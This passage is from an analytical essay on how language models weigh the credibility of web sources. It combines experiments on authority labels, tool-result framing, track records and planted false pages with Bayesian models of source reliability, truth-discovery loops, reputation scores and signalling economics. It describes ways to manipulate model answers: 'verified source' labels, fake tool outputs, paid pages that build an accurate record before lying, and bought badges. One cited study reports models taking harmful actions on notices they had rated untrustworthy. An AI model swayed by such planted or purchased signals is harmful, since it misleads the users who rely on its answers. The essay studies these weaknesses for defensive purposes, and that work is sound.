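| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley call the outcome blanket scepticism, because the models that lost trust in the impossible statistics also lost some trust in the valid ones. The label fits Opus and Sonnet best, but it is too harsh as a general description, since the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. Even so, the checklist was not a reliable defence. It made Qwen and OLMo trust the impossible statistics more, and Sonnet lost much of its trust in good evidence.

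One reason for the scepticism may be that a request to check statistics prompts models to criticise them whether or not they are wrong. When the models reviewed single claims, they criticised every valid one too. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo to separate valid from impossible numbers. The classifiers worked well when a claim stood alone, but were close to chance when it appeared among four sources. A classifier that separated sound methods from irrelevant jargon still worked with four sources. So the models may keep an impression of rigour without the information needed to correct it. The test could have missed a more complex signal, though, and it didn't cover the Claude models or GPT-5.4.

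### Knowing which source is better

A source's track record is a better guide to its reliability than its style. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models use it. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios and gave them to 13 models. In the main test, two observers disagree about a fact. One has been right in seven of eight earlier reports, the other in four of eight. In separate requests, the model says which observer has the better record and which answer it supports. The researchers then swap the records and ask again:

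effect of the swap = share choosing answer B when B's observer has the better record − share choosing B when A's observer has it

The effect is 100 points if the model always chooses the answer from the observer with the better record, and 0 if the record makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues don't treat either choice as correct, because the disputed fact is unknown. But the factor principle suggests that, with nothing else to separate the answers, the model should choose the one the better observer supports. If we take the records at face value and only two answers are possible, that observer's report has a likelihood ratio of (7/8) / (1/8), or 7, and the other's has a ratio of 1.

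Most of the larger models recognised the better record almost perfectly, but they differed in how much they used it. Qwen3.8-27B identified it in 99.5% of cases, yet the swap changed its choices by 0.0 points. GPT-6 Sol identified it every time, and the swap changed its choices by 100.0 points.

The same study measured sensitivity to independence, meaning whether reports came from separate original records or a single shared one. It did so in two ways. A combined test varied independence together with track records and the quality of the evidence. A simpler test kept two speakers and two messages and changed only whether they drew on one evidence root or two. The table gives the results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, with all effects in percentage points:

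| Model | Recognises better record | Effect of swapping records | Independence, combined test | Independence, simpler test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 20.0 |

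GPT-5.4 responded strongly to independence and hardly at all to track records. GPT-6 Sol seems to have done the reverse, although its result in the simpler test shows that it can respond to independence. In the combined test, track records alone moved its choices by 94.3 points, which left little room for other signals to affect them. A model's score on one such test is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves when several signals compete.

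The order of the text also affected some models' answers. Qwen3.5-27B chose an answer 43.7 points more often when its report came second than when it came first. InternVL3.5-14B showed nearly the opposite pattern, and GPT-6 Sol was almost unaffected. So the order in which a system passes retrieved pages to a model can change the answer even when the evidence is the same.

Prompting can change these habits. Zhang and colleagues repeated the relevant facts, including the track records, at the end of the prompt for three Qwen models. For Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the effect of swapping records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging the same facts in a structured list added nothing, but adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect to 64.4 points. Qwen3.6-27B reached 65.0 points with the same rule, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below one point throughout. Telling the model what to use helped,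 as it did with the Amazon sellers. But these prompts supplied true records, which a system reading the open web rarely has.

A model that has to estimate a source's reliability can get the estimate wrong before using it. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with real news sites. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the test attributes altered answers to sites whose reliability outside raters have scored. The models' own ratings of the sites correlated with those scores at 0.41. How much the models changed their beliefs correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.089 with the outside scores. Errors in estimating reliability and errors in using the estimate therefore compound. Newer and larger models were better at judging whether a claim was true, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

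Even a correct rating may not stop a model from acting on bad information. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and Odat (2026) asked tool-using models to rate false notices and then act on them. Depending on the model and test, the models took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases where they had just rated the notice untrustworthy. Without the rating step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. Asking for a rating therefore offers some protection, but tests that ask for one will make models look safer than they are in ordinary use.

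### Labels that anyone can write

The supplement seller from the earlier example could add "according to a verified source" to its page for free. Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested nearly the same phrase in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. They asked eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a particular wrong answer to an unnamed "verified source". With the note, seven of the models gave wrong answers to between 45% and 88% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers.

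Wording mattered a great deal. In all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified source" changed the most. The same wrong answer from a user claiming to be an expert usually had less effect. In three of these models, Kumar and Chopra could also suppress deference to sources by intervening inside the model, while leaving much of its deference to users intact, and vice versa. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore do little to protect it from wrong answers stated confidently on a web page.

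Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models arithmetic problems along with a proposed answer, which was often wrong. All nine models tested this way adopted wrong answers more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", though the user wrote both phrases and no calculator was involved. Answers presented as tool output were also more persuasive than answers from a user, but the name of the tool hardly mattered.

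They describe the models' behaviour with a variant of Bayes' rule that first shrinks the prior log-odds:

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + effect of the report

A Bayesian reasoner keeps its prior odds in full (w = 1), but in the nine models w was between 0.20 and 0.65. At w = 0.4, prior odds of 9 to 1 against a proposed answer shrink to about 2.4 to 1 before the model weighs the report itself. The odds shrank more for tool outputs than for users' sentences, so presenting a claim as a tool's output both makes it more persuasive and reduces the weight the model gives its prior odds. In logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid answers that they had rejected when asked only to check them.

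A claim's position in the conversation may matter less than these results suggest. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of a made-up item and planted a wrong code. The model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when it came from a tool result, and in none of 22 when it came from an earlier assistant message. A repeat four days later gave 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. Bronder then announced two records in advance and presented them side by side, one as a tool result and the other as plain text. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the plain text, so presenting the text as a record to consult was enough for the model to adopt the code.

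Marking the tool result as unchecked in its metadata didn't help either. The model still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, and when the record was correct, it gave the right code in 3 of 12 trials instead of 11. In a separate run, Bronder let the model check the code with a reliable tool. The model did so every time and made no errors. But these results come from one model and one artificial task. Without the checking tool, the model had no reason to think the record was false, so following it was not clearly a mistake.

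Kawada and Kellis give a general argument that labels in text can't solve the problem. A model receives only a transcript. If an honest source and an impostor can both produce the same words, nothing in those words distinguishes them, and the impostor receives whatever extra trust the label brings. They propose checking the origin outside the text, for instance with a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. This would stop the seller from posing as a hospital, but not from paying a publisher that has a valid key.

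### From the laboratory to live search

None of these experiments tracked the effect of a purchased credibility signal through a live web search. Most state the signal in the prompt, but on the web some signals never reach the model. A search engine may count the links to a page, for example, but it usually gives the model only the page's title, address and text. Buying links may therefore make a page easier to find without making the model more likely to believe it. Phrases such as "verified" or "peer-reviewed" are part of the text, so they can affect the model directly.

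The artificial tasks also limit what we can conclude from the results. Many use invented facts, so the model has no prior knowledge to weigh against a bad source. Forced choices can exaggerate the effect of a small preference, although the ranking Schuster and colleagues found largely held when models could decline to answer. Many of the models tested are also small or old. The results may not apply to newer models, since Zhang and colleagues found that even models of similar ability weighed the same evidence very differently.

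Chen and colleagues used real Google results, so their test is closer to live search. They found that a fabricated page's position among the results made little difference. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which used a simulated web, placing one plausible false page at the top of the results sharply reduced the models' accuracy, even though they could reach correct pages. The findings are compatible because the simulation didn't test lower positions. Both sets of researchers inserted the pages themselves, so neither test measured what it would cost to buy the same exposure or trust.

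The planting experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Guerra and colleagues have the opposite weakness. They took place on the real web, but they couldn't separate a signal's effect on the search engine from its effect on the model. Separating the two would require pages that are identical except for one bought signal, along with a record of which pages the system retrieved and the answers it then gave.

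## How much should one report count when the source's reliability is uncertain?

Language models can give too much weight to a confident label and too little to a good track record. To tell when they do, we need to know how much a report should count. If we know how reliable the source is, probability theory gives an exact answer. On the web we rarely know, so we have to judge the claim and the source together, using what we know about each to assess the other.

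### When the reliability is known

Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability r, whichever answer is true. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is then r/(1 − r), so the report shifts the log-odds by:

log(r / (1 − r))

At r = 0.9, a report multiplies the odds by 9, a shift of 9.5 units on Turing's scale. At r = 0.5, the source is no better than a coin toss, so the shift is zero. Below 0.5, the shift is negative, because a source that is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite of what it says.

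A single reliability number is enough only if the source errs equally often in both directions. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of a source that asserts a claim in 90% of the cases where it is true and 20% of those where it is false. An assertion from this source multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If the source considers the question and doesn't assert the claim, the odds fall to an eighth of what they were (0.1/0.8). The supplement seller's errors are far more lopsided, so "safe" on its page is weak evidence, but "dangerous" on the same page would be strong evidence.

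### When the source may or may not be reliable

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) model a source whose reliability is uncertain. With probability ρ, the source is reliable and always reports the truth. Otherwise, it asserts the claim with probability a, whether or not the claim is true. The source's reliability is independent of the claim's truth.

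If the claim is true, the report can come from a reliable source or from an unreliable one that happens to assert it, so its probability is ρ + (1 − ρ)a. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source will assert it, with probability (1 − ρ)a. Dividing the first by the second gives:

likelihood ratio = 1 + ρ / ((1 − ρ)a)

Now let h be the probability of the claim before the report. The total probability of the report is hρ + (1 − ρ)a, and Bayes' rule gives both answers we need:

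probability of the claim after the report = h(ρ + (1 − ρ)a) / (hρ + (1 − ρ)a)

probability that the source is reliable after the report = hρ / (hρ + (1 − ρ)a)

Much depends on a. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, follow Bovens and Hartmann in setting it to 0.5 by default. Real sources don't toss coins, but Merdes and colleagues defend the assumption as a minimal one for a listener who has no idea how an unreliable source picks its answers. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to treating unreliable sources as random and considers systematically biased ones instead. For a seller, we do know something about the bias. An unreliable seller will praise its product in every case, so a = 1 and the formula simplifies:

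likelihood ratio for an interested source = 1 / (1 − ρ)

Suppose the seller also claims that its supplement halves the risk of a stroke. Before reading the page, we gave the claim a probability of 0.01 and the seller a probability of ρ = 0.9 of being reliable. Imagine 1,000 such cases. The claim is true in 10 of them, and reliable sellers make it in 9 of those. Unreliable sellers make the claim in all 100 of their cases, though it is true in only one. Of the resulting 109 reports, 10 are true and 9 come from reliable sellers. The report therefore raises the probability of the claim from 0.01 to only about 0.09, and lowers the probability that the seller is reliable from 0.9 to about 0.08.

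With the same prior and the same initial trust, a source with less of a motive does better:

| Chance that an unreliable source makes the claim (a) | Likelihood ratio | Claim after the report | Trust after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Under these formulas, an interested source (a = 1) needs a ρ of about 0.99 to raise a 1% claim to even odds, however well it writes. Repeating the claim doesn't help. Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second positive report from the same source always adds some support when a is below 1, but at a = 1 an unreliable source was certain to repeat itself, so the second report adds nothing. A report raises trust in its source only if h is greater than a, so an interested source can never become more trustworthy by making a claim that suits it.

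### Should a surprising claim discredit its source?

In the stroke example, trust in the seller collapsed although nobody had checked the claim. People sometimes reason this way too. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 people to rate the reliability of sources from 0 to 10 before and after hearing each one make a claim. Expected claims, for example that drinking a lot helps a severe cough, raised the ratings by about 0.45 points. Unexpected claims, for example that Valium helps, lowered them by about 1.12. In a replication with different participants, expected claims had a similar effect, but unexpected claims lowered the ratings by only about 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

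In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, Olsson (2020) defends judging sources by how expected their messages are. The model behind this defence allows every degree of reliability from always right to always wrong, so a reader can come to treat a source's claims as evidence against themselves. For example, a reader might start with an average estimate of 2/3 for a source's reliability, with higher values proportionally more likely than lower ones. If the source asserts something the reader thinks is 1% likely, the estimate falls to 0.51. If the source repeats the claim, the estimate falls to 0.41, and each further repetition makes the reader believe the claim less.

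This can make people disagree more. In one of Olsson's simulations, John and Mary hear the same source repeat the same claim. Mary starts out 75% confident that it is true and John 25%, and both think the source is probably no better than chance. After 20 rounds, Mary is almost certain that the claim is true and John is almost certain that it is false. Olsson argues that both are rational, and that anyone who disagrees must reject either this way of judging sources or the idea that a source might be biased. Both may be reasoning consistently, but that is a weak reason to use the method in a question-answering system, because one of them ends up confidently wrong.

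The more practical objection is that the method isn't very accurate. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compared it with outcome-based updating, which checks a source's reports against what turned out to be true. In later simulations by Merdes and colleagues, readers received ten reports on one claim from one source. Readers who revised their trust after each report were hardly more accurate than readers who kept it fixed at about 2/3, and neither group could recognise a consistent liar. A source that always lies is as consistent as one that always tells the truth, so a reader who starts with some trust will end up trusting it more. Readers who knew how often such claims are true did better against liars but still made large errors.

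*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) was slightly more encouraging about revising trust. It simulated networks of 50 readers who shared their conclusions. Readers who revised their trust approached the truth faster at first. But when the evidence was right only 66% of the time, readers with fixed trust eventually overtook them, because some networks of readers who revised their trust split into stable opposing camps.

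Processing reports one at a time causes part of the problem. The first report links the reader's opinion of the claim to their opinion of the source, and a program that stores the two as separate numbers loses that link. Its final answer then depends on the order of the reports. Recalculating everything from the original priors fixes this, but Merdes and colleagues object that the revised reliability then goes unused, since the reader always returns to the initial estimate. This is a reasonable objection when there is only one claim, but a retrieval system meets the same sites on many questions, and what it learns about a site from one question can still inform the next.

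A surprising claim should reduce trust in its source only to the extent that the reader's prior rests on good evidence from elsewhere. We know a lot about strokes, and few pills halve the risk, so a seller who claims that one does deserves to lose trust. In a data void, the reader has no such knowledge. If the same seller makes a claim that we consider 50% likely, the claim's probability rises to 0.91 and trust in the seller falls only to 0.82. Reducing trust after surprising claims also penalises an honest researcher who is the first to report something unexpected.

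In experiments by Madsen and colleagues, trust in a source fell when it made an unlikely claim and recovered as more reports agreed. The formulas give the same pattern. If a second interested seller with the same initial trust makes the stroke claim, trust in the first rises from 0.08 to 0.45. This assumes the two sellers are independent, which they may not be, since a payer who can buy one page can usually buy another.

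### Learning reliability without an answer key

Outcome-based updating judges a source against what actually happened instead of the reader's own opinion, so it works only when outcomes become known. Von Sydow and colleagues give the example of pregnancy tests, whose results we can compare with what happens later. A system can do the same for sources that predict elections or football matches, but for most claims on the web, nobody publishes the right answer afterwards.

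In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for cases where several doctors assess the same patients and nobody knows the correct assessments. As Wu summarises it, the method estimates each assessor's error rates from unlabelled data, using the same kind of loop as the truth discovery methods described earlier. In 2007 Yin, Han and Yu applied a similar loop to websites with a program called TruthFinder. Its basic weight for a site with trust t is the logarithm of 1/(1 − t), which has the same form as the interested-source formula.

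Google researchers took the approach to the scale of the web. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, collected 2.8 billion facts by machine and used them to score 119 million pages. They wanted an alternative to counting links, which mostly measure popularity, and they point out that gossip sites often have many links. Much of their model deals with the possibility that the extraction software, and not the page, made the mistake. The part that weighs sources is simpler. If a question has one right answer and n wrong ones, a source with accuracy A adds this much to the score of the answer it gives:

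log(nA / (1 − A))

In the paper's example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. If each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page multiplies the odds of its answer by 15, and the American answer gets a probability of 99.5%. With only one possible wrong answer, each page would multiply the odds by 1.5, and the same majority would give a probability of only 69%. The extra confidence comes from assuming that mistaken sources scatter over many wrong answers and would agree only by coincidence. That assumption fails for sources working for one payer, because they will all give the same wrong answer.

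A small table shows how the loop works. Three sources answer five yes-or-no questions, and the last is whether the supplement is safe with blood thinners:

| Question | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no |
| 5 (safe with blood thinners?) | no | yes | yes |

Every source starts with an accuracy of 0.8, the default that Dong and colleagues use, so each vote multiplies the odds of its answer by 4. On every question two sources outvote one, so the majority answer gets a probability of 0.8. The program then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its answers. A was in the majority on four of the five questions and gets (4 × 0.8 + 0.2)/5, or 0.68. B and C get 0.56.

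In the second round, A's vote multiplies the odds by 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1, while B's and C's multiply them by about 1.3 each. On question 5, B and C together contribute a factor of only 1.6, so A's answer of "no" now has a probability of 0.57 and wins. The loop has selected the minority answer, as it did in the Hawaii example.

Now suppose that one company pays B and C. On questions 1 to 4, where it has nothing to gain, they give the same answers as A. On question 5 they still say "yes". The votes on question 5 haven't changed, but the result has:

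| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B and C careless** | | | | |
| Probability that A is right on question 5 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Estimated accuracy of A | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Estimated accuracy of B and C | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| **B and C paid** | | | | |
| Probability that A is right on question 5 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Estimated accuracy of A | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
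| Estimated accuracy of B and C | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The paid pair wins because it answers correctly when nothing is at stake. Those correct answers raise its weight enough to decide question 5, and the program then counts the false answer as another success. In both versions, the program also reaches certainty after only five questions because it uses its own guesses as evidence.

The starting values also matter. If every source began at 0.2 instead of 0.8, the same arithmetic would reverse every answer, because agreement alone can't distinguish a mostly truthful group from a mostly lying one. Dong and colleagues can replace the default with a starting accuracy based on facts in Freebase, a database of general knowledge. This protects against bad starting values, but not against the paid pair, which would pass any test on the first four questions.

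A more promising fix is to score each site separately by topic, so that accurate answers about vitamins don't raise its score on blood thinners. But data is scarce. The software found only one fact each on more than a billion pages, so Dong and colleagues merge small sources into larger ones, such as all the pages of a website. Merging provides enough facts to estimate a score, but it also lets a false page benefit from the reputation of the rest of the site.

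Their model also assumes that sources are independent. They note that methods for detecting copying existed, but nobody had managed to run them on billions of sources. Hwang and colleagues use a similar loop to estimate the weights for their vote over sources, so their method has the same problem.

### Trust that a source earns in order to spend

In a stream, reports keep arriving and outcomes sometimes follow, so a system needs a score that it can update cheaply. The beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, keeps two counts for each source, g for good reports and b for bad ones:

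score = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

A new source starts with a score of 0.5, and each report changes the score less as the record grows. The supplement site with 199 accurate articles has a score of 0.995. If someone exposes its false article on blood thinners, the score drops to 0.990, which hardly affects how much anyone believes the next article.

The usual remedy is to give older reports less weight by multiplying both old counts by a factor slightly below 1 before adding each new report. With a factor of 0.95, the record never holds more than about 20 reports' worth of evidence. The supplement site now has a score of about 0.95, and one exposed lie lowers it to 0.91. This discounting helps when a site declines or its owner sells its reputation. But it also lets a dishonest site recover, since 45 accurate articles on harmless subjects bring the score back to within 0.005 of where it was. A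 smaller factor makes the penalty larger but the recovery faster.

Neither version accounts for the seller's incentive to build a good record and then lie. Suppose an accurate article about vitamins costs the seller $5, so a record of 199 costs about $1,000. If one believable lie about blood thinners then brings in $20,000 of sales, building the record in order to exploit it is profitable. The seller will stay honest only if the income it would lose through exposure, multiplied by the chance of exposure, is greater than the gain from lying, and exposing a false health claim may take years.

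A system could make this strategy harder by counting only reports on questions where the source had something comparable to gain by lying. Bovens and Hartmann's model suggests that even this isn't strict enough. If a trial later proves the seller right in the example of the 1,000 stroke claims, trust rises from 0.08 back to its starting value of 0.9, because nine of the ten sellers who made the claim when it was true were reliable. An interested source would have made the claim anyway, so being right when the truth suits it tells us nothing new about its honesty, but the beta system would record a success.

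Reports against the source's own interest, such as a seller's warning that its product is dangerous with blood thinners, do raise trust. In the model, an unreliable seller never gives such a warning, so a single one would prove the seller reliable. But a real seller can admit a minor flaw, such as capsules that are hard to swallow, in the hope that readers will then believe what it says about strokes.

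## What does a credential prove when anyone can pay for it?

A seller's warning about blood thinners is more convincing than an admission that its capsules are hard to swallow, because the warning loses the seller more sales. Signalling theory, a branch of economics, applies this reasoning to anything people do to be believed, including buying links, badges, reviews and press coverage.

A credential that anyone can buy may still be good evidence if buying it is unprofitable for dishonest sources. A high price alone doesn't ensure this, and it can make honest sources stop buying the credential before dishonest ones do.

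### Why a diploma can be informative

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considers an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are until after hiring them. In the main example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2, and education makes nobody more productive. Reaching education level y costs a less productive applicant y, counting time and effort as well as money, and a more productive one y/2.

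Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a level y*, and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants will skip the education if 1 > 2 − y*, and more productive ones will get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. At y* = 1.5, a less productive applicant who got the diploma would be left with 0.5, less than the basic wage of 1, while a more productive one is left with 1.25. The diploma therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though nobody learned anything useful.

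Spence shows that if education costs everyone the same, it can't convey information in any stable outcome, although people may still pay for it. Suppose half the applicants are more productive than the other half, and the employer pays 1.5, the average productivity, to those with a diploma and 1 to those without. If a diploma costs everyone 0.4, they will all buy one and be left with 1.1. The employer then learns nothing from the diploma, but an applicant without one would get only 1.

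Spence's employer also sees how productive people turn out to be and adjusts wages if diplomas stop predicting productivity. A retrieval system rarely gets such feedback, so it may keep giving weight to a badge long after dishonest sites have started buying it.

### A badge with a price

On the web, a badge usually costs every buyer the same, but some buyers gain more from it than others. It separates honest from dishonest sites if:

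cost to an honest site < what an honest site gains by having the badge

cost to a dishonest site > what a dishonest site gains by having the badge

Suppose readers trust sites with a certain badge. An honest site gains $200 from this trust, while a dishonest site gains $1,000 because it can sell a product that nobody would buy if they knew the truth. The likelihood ratio of the badge is the probability that an honest site has it, divided by the probability that a dishonest site has it.

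| Terms of the badge | Cost to the honest site | Expected cost to the dishonest site | Who buys | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $100 | both | 1 |
| $500 | $500 | $500 | only the dishonest site | 0 |
| $100, plus a 30% chance of losing $4,000 if the site lies | $100 | $1,300 | only the honest site | unlimited |

Raising the price from $100 to $500 turns a useless badge into evidence against its holder. No price alone can make the badge a sign of honesty, because the dishonest site will also pay any price the honest site will. The penalty works because only the dishonest site expects to pay it. In practice, the ratios would be less extreme because gains vary from site to site.

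A badge affects the weight of a source's claims only by changing ρ, the probability that the source is reliable. If we think an interested seller is 50% likely to be reliable, its claim has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2. A badge that reliable sites hold nine times as often as unreliable ones would raise ρ to 0.9 and the ratio to 10, but the ratio would stay at 2 if both kinds of site bought the badge equally often.

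The penalty has to be fairly accurate, though. To deter the dishonest site, the expected loss must be more than $900, so with $4,000 at stake, the chance of catching a lie must be above 22.5%. Even a 3% chance of being punished by mistake raises the honest site's expected cost to $220, and it will stop buying the badge too.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman explained this by arguing that TRUSTe checked applicants too loosely, so the least trustworthy sites had the most reason to apply. A program that treated the seal as evidence of trustworthiness would have adjusted its ratings in the wrong direction.

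Paid verification on X failed even as evidence of identity. In November 2022, soon after X, then called Twitter, began selling blue check marks for $8 a month, someone bought one for an account posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly and posted that insulin was now free. The real company had to apologise for the confusion. One hoax doesn't show how often buyers of check marks lie, but it shows that an impostor could cause public confusion about a large company for $8. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the paid check mark deceptive.

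### Paying for praise and paying for feedback

Fake reviews provide better evidence on who buys credibility. Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups, and *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked what happened to those sellers' products. Ratings rose briefly, and a temporary change in Amazon's policy let the researchers establish that manipulated ratings have a large effect on sales.

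They also tested whether sellers buy reviews to get good new products noticed. If so, honest customers should keep praising those products after the buying stops. Instead, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for young products. Some of this may be arithmetic, since one-star reviews make up a larger share when the fake five-star ones stop arriving. But He and colleagues conclude that the products involved are mostly low-quality. The same researchers report in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* that sellers also buy reviews for products that already have many reviews and high ratings, so a product's popularity doesn't show that its high rating is genuine.

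A different kind of payment attracted better sellers. In 2012 the Chinese marketplace Taobao let sellers offer buyers a small rebate, such as half a yuan, for leaving feedback. Buyers earned the rebate if software judged their feedback informative enough, whether or not they were pleased. *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (Li, Tadelis and Zhou, 2016) studied almost seven million transactions from 12,857 sellers. Higher-quality sellers were more likely to offer the rebate, and items with it sold nearly 30% more. Feedback became more detailed but no more favourable.

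The rebate meets the separating condition even though every seller pays the same amount per review, because a good seller is paying for praise it has earned, while a bad seller would be paying customers to publish their complaints. Sellers chose when to offer rebates, so other changes they made at the same time could explain part of the increase in sales. Still, Taobao's rebates suggest a better seller and Amazon's fake reviews suggest a worse one, although both are bought. Knowing what a payment was conditional on is therefore more useful than knowing that a source paid for a signal.

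### When visible spending is evidence of quality

Sometimes money can be informative even if it buys nothing but attention. Phillip Nelson made this argument about advertising in 1974, and Milgrom and Roberts formalised it in 1986. Lai and Ng (2023), in *Does Competition Increase Advertising?*, set out the logic for a product whose quality customers discover only by using it. Satisfied customers come back, so a good firm earns more from each new customer than a bad one. Advertising separates the firms if:

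good firm: profit if believed good − advertising ≥ profit if believed bad

bad firm: profit if believed good − advertising ≤ profit if believed bad

An advertisement can signal that a firm is good without containing any information, as long as customers see that it was expensive and know that a bad firm wouldn't have earned the money back.

For publishers, suppose there are two newsletters about medicines, one careful and one sloppy, and neither would have subscribers without advertising. A $5,000 campaign brings either one 1,000 trial subscribers who pay $1 each, and those who are satisfied then pay another $10. The careful newsletter satisfies 80% of them and takes in $9,000, while the sloppy one satisfies 20% and takes in $3,000. Only the careful newsletter earns back the $5,000, so running the campaign is evidence that a newsletter is careful.

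The argument works for publishers that depend on subscriptions and whose readers can tell when the information was wrong, as they can with weather forecasts or football scores. It is much weaker for medical advice. Most people who follow bad advice to take a supplement with blood thinners may notice nothing wrong, and will renew their subscriptions. If the sloppy newsletter satisfies 80% of its readers too, it can afford the same campaign.

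The result reverses if the sloppy newsletter can profit from even one lie. Suppose it also sells each trial subscriber a useless pill at a profit of $20. It now takes in $23,000 and can outspend the careful newsletter. A reader who treats campaign size as evidence of quality will then trust the wrong one.

For advertising to signal quality, publishers must also expect to still be in business when readers come back. Lai and Ng add a chance that the firm closes before then. If both newsletters were certain to close after the trial month, each would take in $1,000 from subscriptions, and no amount of advertising could distinguish them. A moderate risk of closure reduces what a good firm gets back from advertising, but it can also make imitation more tempting for a bad firm, so that the good firm has to spend more to stand out. Lai and Ng say that empirical research has not settled whether advertising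 signals quality.

*Dissipative Advertising Signals Quality even without Repeat Purchases* (2008) finds that, in theory, advertising and price together can reveal quality even in a one-off sale, when both quality and production costs are uncertain. This is little help with free web pages because the result depends on price. A language model also usually can't see what a publisher spends on advertising, so it would need to get that information another way.

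### Reputations for sale and disposable names

The need for repeat business keeps a publisher honest only as long as the owner depends on it, and the owner can sell the publication. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name with a history, and whose customers can't see when the name changes hands. In the model, firms actively trade names, and there is no stable outcome in which only good firms buy the good names. If only good firms bought them, customers would treat a good name as proof of quality and pay more for it. A bad firm could then buy a good name and charge the higher price until customers discovered its quality.

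Tadelis later argued that being able to sell a reputation gives owners a reason to keep up standards until they retire, because a damaged name sells for less. But readers depend on whoever owns the name now. Suppose a pharmacist retires and sells a respected website. An honest successor expects to earn $2,000 from it, while a supplement seller expects to earn $20,000 from one believable lie about blood thinners. The supplement seller can outbid the honest successor and acquire a record of accuracy it didn't earn.

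The result depends on customers not seeing the sale, so a system that detected changes of ownership could reset the site's record. This wouldn't catch a seller who pays for one sponsored article, since the site's owner stays the same.

A source can also escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. Douceur, who showed how one party can pose as many through Sybil identities, considered requiring each identity to prove that it controls some computing resources. If the system tests all identities at the same moment, a party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten members. If it tests them at different times, the party can reuse the same resources to pass as any number of members. In economic terms, such a test puts a price on each identity, and a party will buy identities as long as they are worth more than they cost.

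Cheap identities also weaken penalties. In the badge example, the dishonest site stayed away because it had a 30% chance of losing $4,000. If a site caught lying can start again with a new domain and badge for $300, it will never pay more than that for being caught. The expected cost of buying the badge and lying then falls from $1,300 to $190. Since the dishonest site gains $1,000, buying the badge is profitable again. The $4,000 penalty deters it only if someone collects the money in advance as a deposit.

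### Rewarding a signal changes what it measures

The number of links to a site may be a good sign of reliability until it affects the site's income. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) explains why, using a model in which people differ both in how they would behave without a reward and in how easily they can game the measure. As the reward grows, the measure reveals more about people's ability to game it and less about how they would behave without it.

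In a simple version, a site that buys x extra links pays x²/(2 × its gaming ability), so each additional link costs more than the last. It stops buying when the next link would cost as much as it earns, which gives:

links = natural links + reward per link × gaming ability

Suppose a hospital has 50 natural links and a gaming ability of 1, while a supplement seller has 10 natural links and a gaming ability of 10.

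| Reward per link | Hospital's links | Seller's links |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | 51 | 20 |
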